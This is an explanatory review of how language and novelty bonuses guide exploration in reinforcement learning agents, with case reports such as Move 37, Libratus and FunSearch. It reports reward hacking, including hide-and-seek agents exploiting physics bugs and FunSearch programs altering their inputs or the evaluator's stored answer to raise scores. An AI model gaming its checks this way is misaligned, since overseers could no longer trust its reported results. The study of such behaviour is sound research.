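# Using language to guide the open-ended exploration of reinforcement learning agents

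## Exploration, reward and language: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes an environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. This works well when rewards are frequent, but when they are rare the agent has little to learn from. Its progress then depends heavily on exploration, meaning what it tries before it has learned which actions bring reward.

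Most ways of directing exploration are numerical, such as a bonus for reaching a situation the agent has not met before. A newer approach uses language to describe what an agent has found, suggest what it might try next, or evaluate what it has done. A language model (a network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) can supply this language without a person on hand. This is useful because text contains much of what people know about what is worth trying. The worry is that a freer and better-informed search also gets better at finding unwanted solutions.

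### A key and a door

In an example task, a program moves around a walled grid of squares that contains a key, a locked door, and a green goal square on the far side of the door. The program is the agent, and the grid is its environment. The agent chooses its next action using a rule called its policy, and learning means changing the policy.

Researchers use this puzzle as a standard test. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, part of a free collection of grid worlds, the agent sees a patch of seven by seven squares and has seven actions, two of which have no use there. The agent earns a task reward of between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for taking fewer steps. It earns 0 if it runs out of time, and picking up the key and opening the door add no reward.

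An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Suppose it must take twenty correct actions in a row to reach the goal, and one action in ten is correct at each step. The chance of getting all twenty right is (1/10)²⁰, so a simulator running a million attempts a second would take about three million years, on average, to produce one success. Real puzzles are easier, because several routes lead to the goal and a wrong action seldom ends the attempt. But each additional step that the agent must get right still multiplies the expected time to a success.

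Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, make the same calculation for an Atari game whose first reward is also a key. The player has to get down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder, and the probabilities of these steps multiply. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They also consider a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff and one of the two actions at each step makes it fall. With N steps, random action needs on the order of 2ᴺ tries, which is about a million for twenty steps. If the agent instead starts one step from the end, learns that step, then starts two steps from the end and so on, the total falls to the order of N², or 400. The hard part is therefore finding the reward, since learning from it afterwards is comparatively quick. However, this method only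 works if somebody already has a recording of success.

### Sparse and deceptive reward

A task reward is sparse if random behaviour almost never earns it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example, in which a simulated robot arm was rewarded only for putting an object on one particular shelf. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ran for a billion frames without earning a reward.

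Another option is to reward partial progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine and earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to it. The robot may drive into a dead end close to the machine, and then it loses reward with every step back out. A reward is deceptive when its early increases lead away from the best solution. Deceptive reward is usually worse than sparse reward, because it gives the agent wrong information rather than none.

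Penalties can also mislead an agent by discouraging exploration. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and is also instructed to avoid damage to itself. Early on, moving around leads to damage far more often than to survivors, so the robot learns to stay put. Much the same happens in the Atari game Pitfall, which scatters 32 positive rewards over 255 rooms and gives small penalties for many actions. Standard agents learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start.

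### Paying for novelty

The usual answer to sparse reward is to add a second reward for exploring. The agent then learns from

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β is a weight that the designers choose. The simplest intrinsic reward counts visits. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a state. A first visit earns 1, a fourth earns 0.5, a hundredth earns 0.1. On the largest version of the key-and-door puzzle PPO struggled without a bonus, while the agent with the count bonus learned to fetch the key and scored best of the methods they compared.

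That result came from agents that received a compact code for each square as input. When Kayal and colleagues gave the agents colour images instead, counting did badly on most of their puzzles, even though they first reduced each image to a short code. The images contained a lot of irrelevant pixel detail, and the short codes didn't preserve the features that mattered. How well a novelty bonus works depends on which states it treats as the same, and much of the case for using language is based on this.

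Another common bonus, called curiosity, uses prediction error instead of counts. The agent trains a network to predict its next observation, and the intrinsic reward is the size of the error, on the theory that unfamiliar places are hard to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this bonus in a maze of nine rooms with the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received the curiosity bonus typically ended up reaching it every time.

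The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. A random channel stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the prediction error doesn't shrink and the agent keeps earning the bonus. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This is known as the noisy TV problem, in which an agent keeps getting rewarded for seeing meaningless changes.

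The same problem can arise without a television in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes one from Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. In this role-playing game an agent may act tens of thousands of times before it earns a significant reward, so Whidden added a novelty bonus. The program stored shrunken images of the screen. Whenever the current screen differed from every stored image by more than a set threshold, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new image.

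At first this worked, and the agent quickly left its starting room. But it then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, animated flowers and walking characters kept combining into screens that counted as new. In Whidden's words, "our objective was better satisfied by watching the flowers and waves" than by setting out on a journey. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, so the animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

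The fix was easy because anybody could see what the agent was looking at. In principle, though, raising the threshold can also leave real discoveries unrewarded, because some of them, such as a key disappearing from the floor, change very few pixels.

A more principled remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first remedy proposed, in 1991. In a recent version, from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), one network predicts the next observation and a second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error. Predictions of static on a screen don't improve, so static earns no reward on average. These agents reached more of a noisy maze than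 agents with rival bonuses did, but the paper still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. Even with a perfect filter for noise, an agent could be rewarded for getting steadily better at predicting something unimportant.

### Three jobs for language

Language can describe states, so an agent's novelty bonus can be based on words instead of pixels. A caption is a short text describing what the agent sees or has just done. In Whidden's game, a caption such as "you are standing by some flowers" would stay the same through every frame of the animation. A 1/√N bonus on that caption would fall to about 0.03 by its thousandth appearance, while the first "you have entered a new town" would earn the full 1. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape, would have avoided this trap, but might fall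 into another one at the higher level.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, describe what such a trap would look like. An agent that collects new descriptions could spend its time on every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Each arrangement has a different description, and none is worth having. (There is an opposite risk as well: a caption that leaves out the key makes finding the key worth nothing.)

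The case for having language propose goals is that people use prior knowledge to explore, and language models have picked up some of that knowledge from text. In a video game, people expect keys to open doors and snakes to be dangerous, and Du and colleagues cite evidence that players explore far less well when experimenters remove such cues. Keys and doors appear together often in text, so a language model given the caption "you see a key and a locked door" can suggest picking up the key. The agent then earns a reward if a caption of what it did is close enough in meaning to the suggestion. A reward computed from words in this way is called a language-based reward. In the earlier example of twenty steps with ten options each, if good suggestions narrowed the options to two at each step, the chance of a random success would rise from one in a hundred billion billion to about one in a million,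 but bad suggestions could exclude the one action that works.

The remaining use of language is to judge behaviour after the agent has acted. A language model reads captions of the behaviour and either scores them or picks the better of two. Motif, for example, turns a language model's preferences between captions from the game NetHack into a reward. The language model is then the evaluator, the general term for whatever scores an agent's behaviour, whether a program, a trained model or a person. Judging suits aims that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. However, the agent learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake.

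The idea of guiding exploration with descriptions is older than today's language models. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) turned descriptions of play in the arcade game Frogger into advice that sped up learning on new maps. Simulated teachers produced these descriptions from a grammar built on things people had said.

### Search without a fixed end

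Unlike the key-and-door puzzle, which ends when the agent reaches the green square, open-ended search has no fixed final goal. It is meant to keep producing new and useful things, an idea that researchers have formalised in terms of what an observer can learn to predict. Such a search cannot keep only what scores well now. Dharna and colleagues describe the principle of stepping stones, on which a state with a low score but interesting properties may later lead to something valuable. The search therefore relies heavily on judgements of interestingness, that is, whether something is worth pursuing and not merely new. Visit counts cannot supply that judgement, which is one of the things researchers hope to get from language models.

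An exploring agent also needs to remember the states it has reached. Intrinsic reward gets used up, so an agent that partly explores one area and then moves to another may find no bonus left along the path back, and fail to return to the frontier it had reached. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. On the robot-arm task, it found ways to get the object onto all four shelves, some by setting it down gently and others by throwing it. An agent given a count bonus based on the same description of states found no reward at all. Better descriptions, whether in language or another form, would not by themselves prevent detachment.

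An agent can earn its reward in ways its designers did not foresee, and only some of these are welcome. For example, a robot might have to move boxes from a shelf into a van, with a reward that rises as a sensor under the shelf registers less weight. The designers expect it to carry the boxes one at a time. One robot props a plank between the shelf and the van and slides the boxes across in a tenth of the time. Another pushes them off the back of the shelf onto the floor. Both earn the full reward. Using the plank is a creative solution, which is one that is new, works as intended and surprises the designers. Pushing the boxes onto the floor is an unintended solution, which earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

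The sensor gives the same reading for both robots. The robots differ in how well they do what the designers wanted, and the designers had written down only part of that. If one box in fifty comes off the plank dented, the designers may have to work out afterward what they wanted.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

A sound case report proves that something can happen, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose the 26 accounts in their collection because they were surprising. Sixteen were newly documented from the researchers involved. The collection leaves out uneventful training runs, so nobody can use it to compute a rate.

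The 2ᴺ result for the cliff walk is guaranteed only if nothing the agent learns at one step helps it at another. That assumption is at least partly false for most agents built on neural networks, so although the result explains why exploration gets hard so fast, it does not predict how long a given agent will take in a given game.

Controlled experiments are the best evidence about causes. Burda and colleagues ran the same kinds of agent in the same maze with and without the television, so the television probably caused the slower learning. But an experiment's result may not hold under other conditions. In the study by Kayal and colleagues, counting beat every other bonus when the agents received grid codes, but when they received images, it did slightly worse on two of the puzzles than a bonus that only rewarded random actions.

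Watching agents explore freely can reveal behaviour that no experimenter thought to test for. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward. When two such agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Across 48 Atari games, one version of the curious agent outscored random play in about three quarters, even though it was not trained on the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that much of this success may come from the games' design, since designers lay out levels so that a player who keeps finding new things also keeps scoring. If that is right, the same agent could do much worse in an environment that was not designed for a player.

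## Case reports of agents finding solutions nobody expected

Trial and error can be creative, even though an agent only shifts towards behaviour that has already earned reward. A reward measures how good a result is without specifying how to get it, so an agent that keeps varying its behaviour can find methods that nobody described to it. David Silver, a lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, makes this argument in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. He says the program makes "micro discoveries", keeps whatever works for now, and builds on them millions of times.

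Whether the results deserve the word depends on the definition. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, discuss the one by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, on which an idea or product is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Patent law asks for much the same: an invention has to be novel, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. An observer can apply these tests to a finished product without settling what went on inside the program that made it. (On a stricter view, creativity also requires the right kind of process or person, and Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's AI agents fall short of that.)

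The answers to these tests depend on who is judging. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a search program that assembled virtual optics experiments, at first at random, and added each useful arrangement to its own toolbox. Krenn gave the program enough equipment to make two pairs of entangled photons, with three possible joint states per pair, and thought the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found an arrangement with ten. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it used a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about, and that nobody had connected the technique with entanglement before. The solution was therefore a complete surprise to Krenn but only partly new to physics.

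### Move 37

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalls that players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones of making a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague explaining the match to the staff paused and spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move.

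AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The program had first learned to predict human moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. An agent that only imitated people would almost never have played the move. AlphaGo won the game, but that alone doesn't prove that any particular move was good. Better evidence of the move's value is that, in Silver's words, "it's part of Go knowledge now".

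AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, is a cleaner case because it learned from the rules alone, without any human games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, a few months after Master had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Over 40 days of self-play, it rediscovered the joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people had never played. The rediscoveries make it harder to dismiss the new sequences as quirks of a program that had never learned the old ones.

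*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player wins. Taken literally, this difference means that the best human would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600. Nobody has measured this directly, because researchers can only rate such programs by playing them against each other.

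### Did people learn from it?

If the new moves were valuable, human players should have gained from studying them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reported that the quality of play stayed about level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also started to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had contributed less to good play, on average, than familiar ones.

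A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. A natural experiment gives stronger evidence that it did. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also dates the general improvement to early 2017, when a free program of this kind came out. This suggests that daily practice with a strong program caused the improvement, more than the example of one famous move did.

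Shin and colleagues measured quality with an AI program, so a player who copies AI moves will score better more or less automatically. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the move such a program would choose. The improvement is probably real, because copying a much stronger player does help people win, but it is weaker evidence that people have become more inventive themselves.

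### Very large bets

Poker players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to include bluffing. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Dharna and colleagues call it "neural-network-based", but that does not match Brown and Sandholm's account.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus first solved a simplified version of poker using counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays against itself many times, keeps a running total at each decision of how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts towards the alternatives with the highest totals. This is still learning by trial and error, but without a neural network. From the third betting round on, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy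 for the rest of the hand, and did so again after every bet by its opponent. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that the training needed no expert knowledge of poker.

Human poker players usually scale their bets to the pot, the money already on the table. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown explains that with $100 in the pot, they might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Experts with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one. They lost even though they received a log each evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day, which players normally never see.

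A huge bet can make sense because the opponent has to win more often to break even by calling it. If the pot holds $100 and a player bets $100, the opponent pays $100 for a chance at $200 and breaks even by winning a third of the time. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent pays $10,000 for a chance at $10,100 and needs to win almost half the time. A player who makes such bets with an unbeatable hand slightly more than half the time, and with a worthless hand otherwise, leaves the opponent with no profitable way to call.

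Libratus's overbets were clearly valuable and surprising, but only partly new. Brown says that weak players had always made them, which is why good players avoided them. Libratus added a mix of hands that made the bets work. Brown also says that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, but he helped make the program, and there is no study of poker comparable to the one on Go.

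### From shelters to surfing on boxes

In the cases so far, the rules of the game were exactly what the designers wanted. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes what can happen when the rules are those of a physics simulator. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a virtual playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for finding them. No agent received reward for exploring or touching objects.

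At first the playground had no outer edge. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. After the researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it, the two teams went through as many as six strategies.

After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build a shelter by wedging boxes into doorways and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million rounds to learn to bring a ramp and jump over the wall. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps where they were no use to the seekers. Next, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a seeker holding on to the box underneath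 it could move both. The hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes as well. They also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would go through the wall and out of the game.

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the agents kept learning without anyone designing new tasks. Baker and colleagues found the sequence of strategies fairly robust across runs as long as they varied the playground at random, but it depended heavily on the scale of training.

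The shelters were valuable, but they were new only to the agents. The researchers had supplied lockable boxes and hoped the agents would use them. Box surfing was far more surprising, and its value depends on what the environment was for. It wins the game as the simulator defines it. But according to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted strategies that a person might try and that didn't exploit flaws in the physics. By that standard, surfing is an unintended solution, and a real robot could not use it.

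### Two seconds of stable plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber for fusion research in which magnetic coils hold an extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from the walls. Without constant correction, the plasma touches the wall, loses its energy and damages the chamber. Engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years tuning a separate controller for each coil. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single agent to control all the coils.

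Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, described the work in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL. The agent learned in a simulator and then controlled the real machine, setting 19 signals ten thousand times a second. Its reward rose as the outline of the plasma got closer to a target shape. For exploration, the team relied only on the random variation that the learning algorithm already included.

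The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the physicists had thought impossible. It partly used coils that the engineers had installed for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. According to Riedmiller, a human engineer would never have tried this, because the engineers knew about the strain. The people who designed the agent's reward didn't know about it, and the agent had no information about it. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid that something would eventually break. The team ruled out that use of the coils, and the agent learned a different strategy.

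Riedmiller also says that the original strategy led to "an interesting physical insight" that the physicists had not been aware of. The same behaviour was therefore both a discovery about plasma and an unacceptable way to run the machine, whereas in the example of the boxes and the van, the creative solution and the unintended one came from separate robots. The controller did exactly what the team had asked in a new way, but it caused strain that the reward did not account for. If the team had known to forbid that use of the coils from the start, they would have avoided the strain but probably missed the insight.

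This account is one researcher's spoken recollection and includes no figure for the strain, so it doesn't establish how close the machine came to damage. In it, the people who knew the hardware noticed the problem, whereas someone who looked only at the reward would have seen a success.

### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is the first system in this section to use language. A language model writes short programs, and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch is not strictly a reinforcement learning agent, because the language model never learns from the scores, but the system as a whole improves by trial and error, and the language model determines what it tries.

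Its best-known result concerns a puzzle that resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options each. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set, and the largest one has 20 cards. The puzzle is to find how large a cap set can be when the cards have n features. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6, where it is 112.

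Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, started by writing an evaluator and a fixed outline of a program. The outline builds a cap set by adding one card at a time, always taking the card with the highest priority that doesn't complete a set. The language model only has to write the function that assigns the priorities. The search then repeats these steps:

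1. The system picks one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and draws two programs from it, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. It puts both into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, followed by the empty heading of a third version.
3. The language model writes the third version.
4. The evaluator runs it, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise scores it by the size of the cap set it builds.
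5. The new program joins the same island.

Every four hours the system also clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving island. The islands keep several lines of search going at once, so the whole search doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea.

After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a program for n = 8 that builds a cap set of 512 cards. The previous record was 496, so the model couldn't have copied this one from published work. The cap set is also easy to verify. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set, so a checker only has to confirm that this third card is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected FunSearch to work so well, since the language model had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

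A related result needed people as well. Mathematicians want to know by what factor the largest cap set grows with each added feature, and they had shown that the factor is at least 2.2180. FunSearch raised this lower limit to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of features alike. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, although it remains far from the best known upper limit of 2.756. The researchers could spot the symmetry only because the search had produced a readable program, whereas most computer searches would have produced a long list of numbers.

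Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the language model as a source of varied and valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Older methods for evolving programs made random edits, and researchers had to design the types of edits for each problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so more of its edits make sense. The method works best when an evaluator can score candidates quickly and detect small improvements, which many interesting problems don't allow.

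The evaluator is also a weak point. Novikov's team saw programs raise their scores by altering their own inputs, by returning output that the scoring code handled badly, and in one case by changing the stored answer that the evaluator checked them against. This doesn't cast doubt on the 512 cards, which anyone can check independently.

### Discoveries of 2026, and Sutton's objection

Language models have since produced new results without a purpose-built search of this kind. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions and generalising from the pattern. A different version of the model reached the same formula by reasoning alone, and proved it. Dharna and colleagues cite several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems solved in 2026, one of them with a proof in Lean, a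 language that lets a computer check every step. They also cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be inverted. The mathematician Terence Tao analysed the counterexample in July.

That same month Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a talk that such models cannot discover anything on their own. Jin Yezi (2026) reported the talk for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *Father of Reinforcement Learning: Static Data Has Hit Its Ceiling*. Sutton's argument is roughly that a language model learns to continue text as a person would, but has no goal and receives no reward, so it cannot tell whether an action went well or a statement is true. In his view, it can therefore only pass on what people already know, and new knowledge has to come from an agent's own interaction with the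 world. He gives AlphaGo and the mathematical program AlphaProof as examples.

Move 37 fits this argument. The part of AlphaGo trained on human games estimated a 1-in-10,000 probability that a human would play the move, and AlphaGo identified it as a good move only through a search guided by winning and losing.

However, this argument is out of date for current models. After training them to imitate text, developers now also use reinforcement learning, often with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming, so the models get feedback on whether they succeeded. The claim that today's models cannot discover anything is also hard to reconcile with the results of 2026.

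FunSearch bears on a narrower version of the claim, about imitation alone. Its language model had learned from existing text and code, and did not change during the search. On its own, the model would have produced a million programs with no indication of which were good. The evaluator supplied that feedback, which Sutton considers essential. Sutton could reasonably count this as support, since the discovery came from testing ideas against something outside the model. But the ideas came from a model trained on human work, so that kind of training does not limit a system to what people already know, provided something else checks its output.

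Franceschelli and Musolesi take a position in between, using Boden's distinction between creativity that combines familiar ideas or explores an existing field and creativity that transforms the field by making previously inconceivable ideas possible. They accept that language-model agents can combine and explore, and count the physics formula as an example. They argue that the agents cannot yet transform a field, because a model that picks likely continuations stays within existing ways of thinking unless further training has moved it beyond them. But a long series of likely steps can lead to a very unlikely result, and a search can generate a million candidates and keep only the strangest one that works. Franceschelli and Musolesi also concede that there may be no way to test for transformational creativity, which makes their claim difficult to refute.

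### Where the stories come from

Many of these accounts were published in *AI Finds A Way*, the sequel to a 2018 collection about evolutionary algorithms. Researchers had been telling each other such stories for years without writing them down, and nobody knew how many were true. How Dharna and colleagues gathered the accounts affects what the collection can prove. They put out a call through their networks and on social media, and also wrote to people who had told them good stories before, for instance in casual conversation at a conference.

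The call asked for cases "where AI acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially ones that might seem unsafe. Cases had to be surprising to be included, so the fact that they are surprising is not a finding. The request for unsafe cases probably skewed the collection towards failures, including several in which language guided or judged the search. However, the editors mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so most of the surprises arose during other work.

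Most of the people reporting these cases also built the systems they describe. They know things about those systems that nobody else does, but they also have a reason to remember a result as more surprising than it was. The mistake about Libratus shows that even a careful collection can include incorrect details.

Some solutions recur. A six-legged robot learned to move upside down, and a simulated humanoid trained with a different algorithm later learned something similar, sliding along on its hips with its feet off the ground. This makes it a little less likely that such behaviour is peculiar to one method.

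People rarely write up searches that found nothing, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues did so for FunSearch. They report that every run on the easier problem of the growth rate improved on the earlier record, while only four of the 140 runs searching for the set of 512 cards found it. At that rate, a team that could do only ten runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding the set.

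## Theory: why a search needs guidance and what words can add

Most of the systems in these cases had a score that rose as they improved, such as games won or the size of a cap set. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that on ambitious problems such a score often stops a search from succeeding. They use the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which would count as a step backwards if progress were measured by how far apart the fingers were.

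A score for progress can be deceptive because it favours whatever already resembles the goal, while the stepping stones to a distant goal may not resemble it at all. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* goes further and concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score becomes for guiding the search.

### Rewarding nothing but novelty

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective. It is an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of small neural networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. No network learns while it is acting, but the search as a whole still works by trial and error. A network's score is the average difference between its behaviour, x, and the k most similar behaviours on record, μ₁ to μₖ:

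ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

The record consists of the current population and an archive. Any behaviour that scores above a threshold goes into the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found.

Lehman and Stanley tried this on a simulated robot in a maze. They defined its behaviour as the spot where it stood when time ran out, and the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between the spots. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops in an unvisited corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, scores about 122. The position of the goal doesn't affect the score, and the program checks whether the robot has reached it only to end the run.

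For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary method with a score for stopping close to the goal, and again with a random score. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

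On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, the robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning scores at random. But Lehman and Stanley drew both mazes with dead ends near the goal, so the results show how much a deceptive score can hurt a search but leave open how many real problems are like this.

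The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. With two outer walls gone, the robot could leave the maze for an endless empty plain, where it could keep reaching new stopping places without any skill at getting around walls. In the closed maze, the easy new places ran out, and the robot then had to get past obstacles to reach others.

Most environments of practical interest are more like the open maze. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) imagine an agent that starts in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelette. A novelty bonus rewards it for visiting every room, when it would do better to stay in the kitchen and use the stove. In a large environment, something other than walls has to limit the search.

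### Counting captions instead of states

Mu and colleagues propose using language to guide exploration because one description can cover many states that differ only in superficial details, such as kitchens with appliances of different colours.

Suppose a room has 25 squares and contains an agent, a key, a ball and a box. If each is on its own square, there are 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 possible arrangements. If the agent is carrying one of the three objects, there are another 3 × 25 × 24 × 23 = 41,400, which brings the total to 345,000 states. If captions mention only what the agent is holding, which is nothing, the key, the ball or the box, then all 345,000 states share four captions.

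An agent with a 1/√N bonus on exact states could shuffle the objects around for 10,000 steps and earn up to 10,000, because each new arrangement receives the full bonus of 1. If the bonus is on captions instead, 10,000 steps under one caption earn about 199 in total, and the last step earns 0.01. Picking up the key for the first time produces a new caption and earns 1, a hundred times as much as another step of shuffling.

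Captions slow the search when they omit a detail that matters. Suppose the door has a dial with 1,000 numbers, one of which opens it, and the agent can turn the dial by one number at a time in either direction. If the agent gets a bonus for each new number, it has a reason to keep turning the same way, and it reaches the right number after about 500 turns on average. If every turn produces the caption "you turn the dial", all turns earn the same bonus. An agent that turns the dial at random revisits the same numbers and needs about 167,000 turns on average, more than 300 times as many.

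So the benefit depends on which states share a description. Lehman and Stanley's experiments in the hard maze give some evidence of this. They divided the maze into a grid and treated all stopping places within a square as the same. With a four-by-four grid, which distinguishes only 16 behaviours, the search still found a solution, but took about three times the usual number of trials. When they instead grouped stopping places by distance from the goal, regardless of direction, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That grouping has far more than 16 categories, but it can put a dead end and a place on the way out in the same category.

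Another of their tests suggests that the count of 345,000 states exaggerates the problem. They recorded 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last one, which made the space of possible behaviours enormous, and novelty search did about as well as before. They think this is because the search starts with tiny networks that can produce only simple behaviour, so it reaches the endless complicated variations late. A reinforcement learning agent that starts with a full-sized network could run into those variations from the beginning.

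Even with a good set of captions, an agent still needs a way to choose which ones are worth pursuing. In the games that Mu and colleagues used, most captions described events that didn't help with the task.

### Defining open-endedness and interestingness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or the successive policies of an agent, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error about artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

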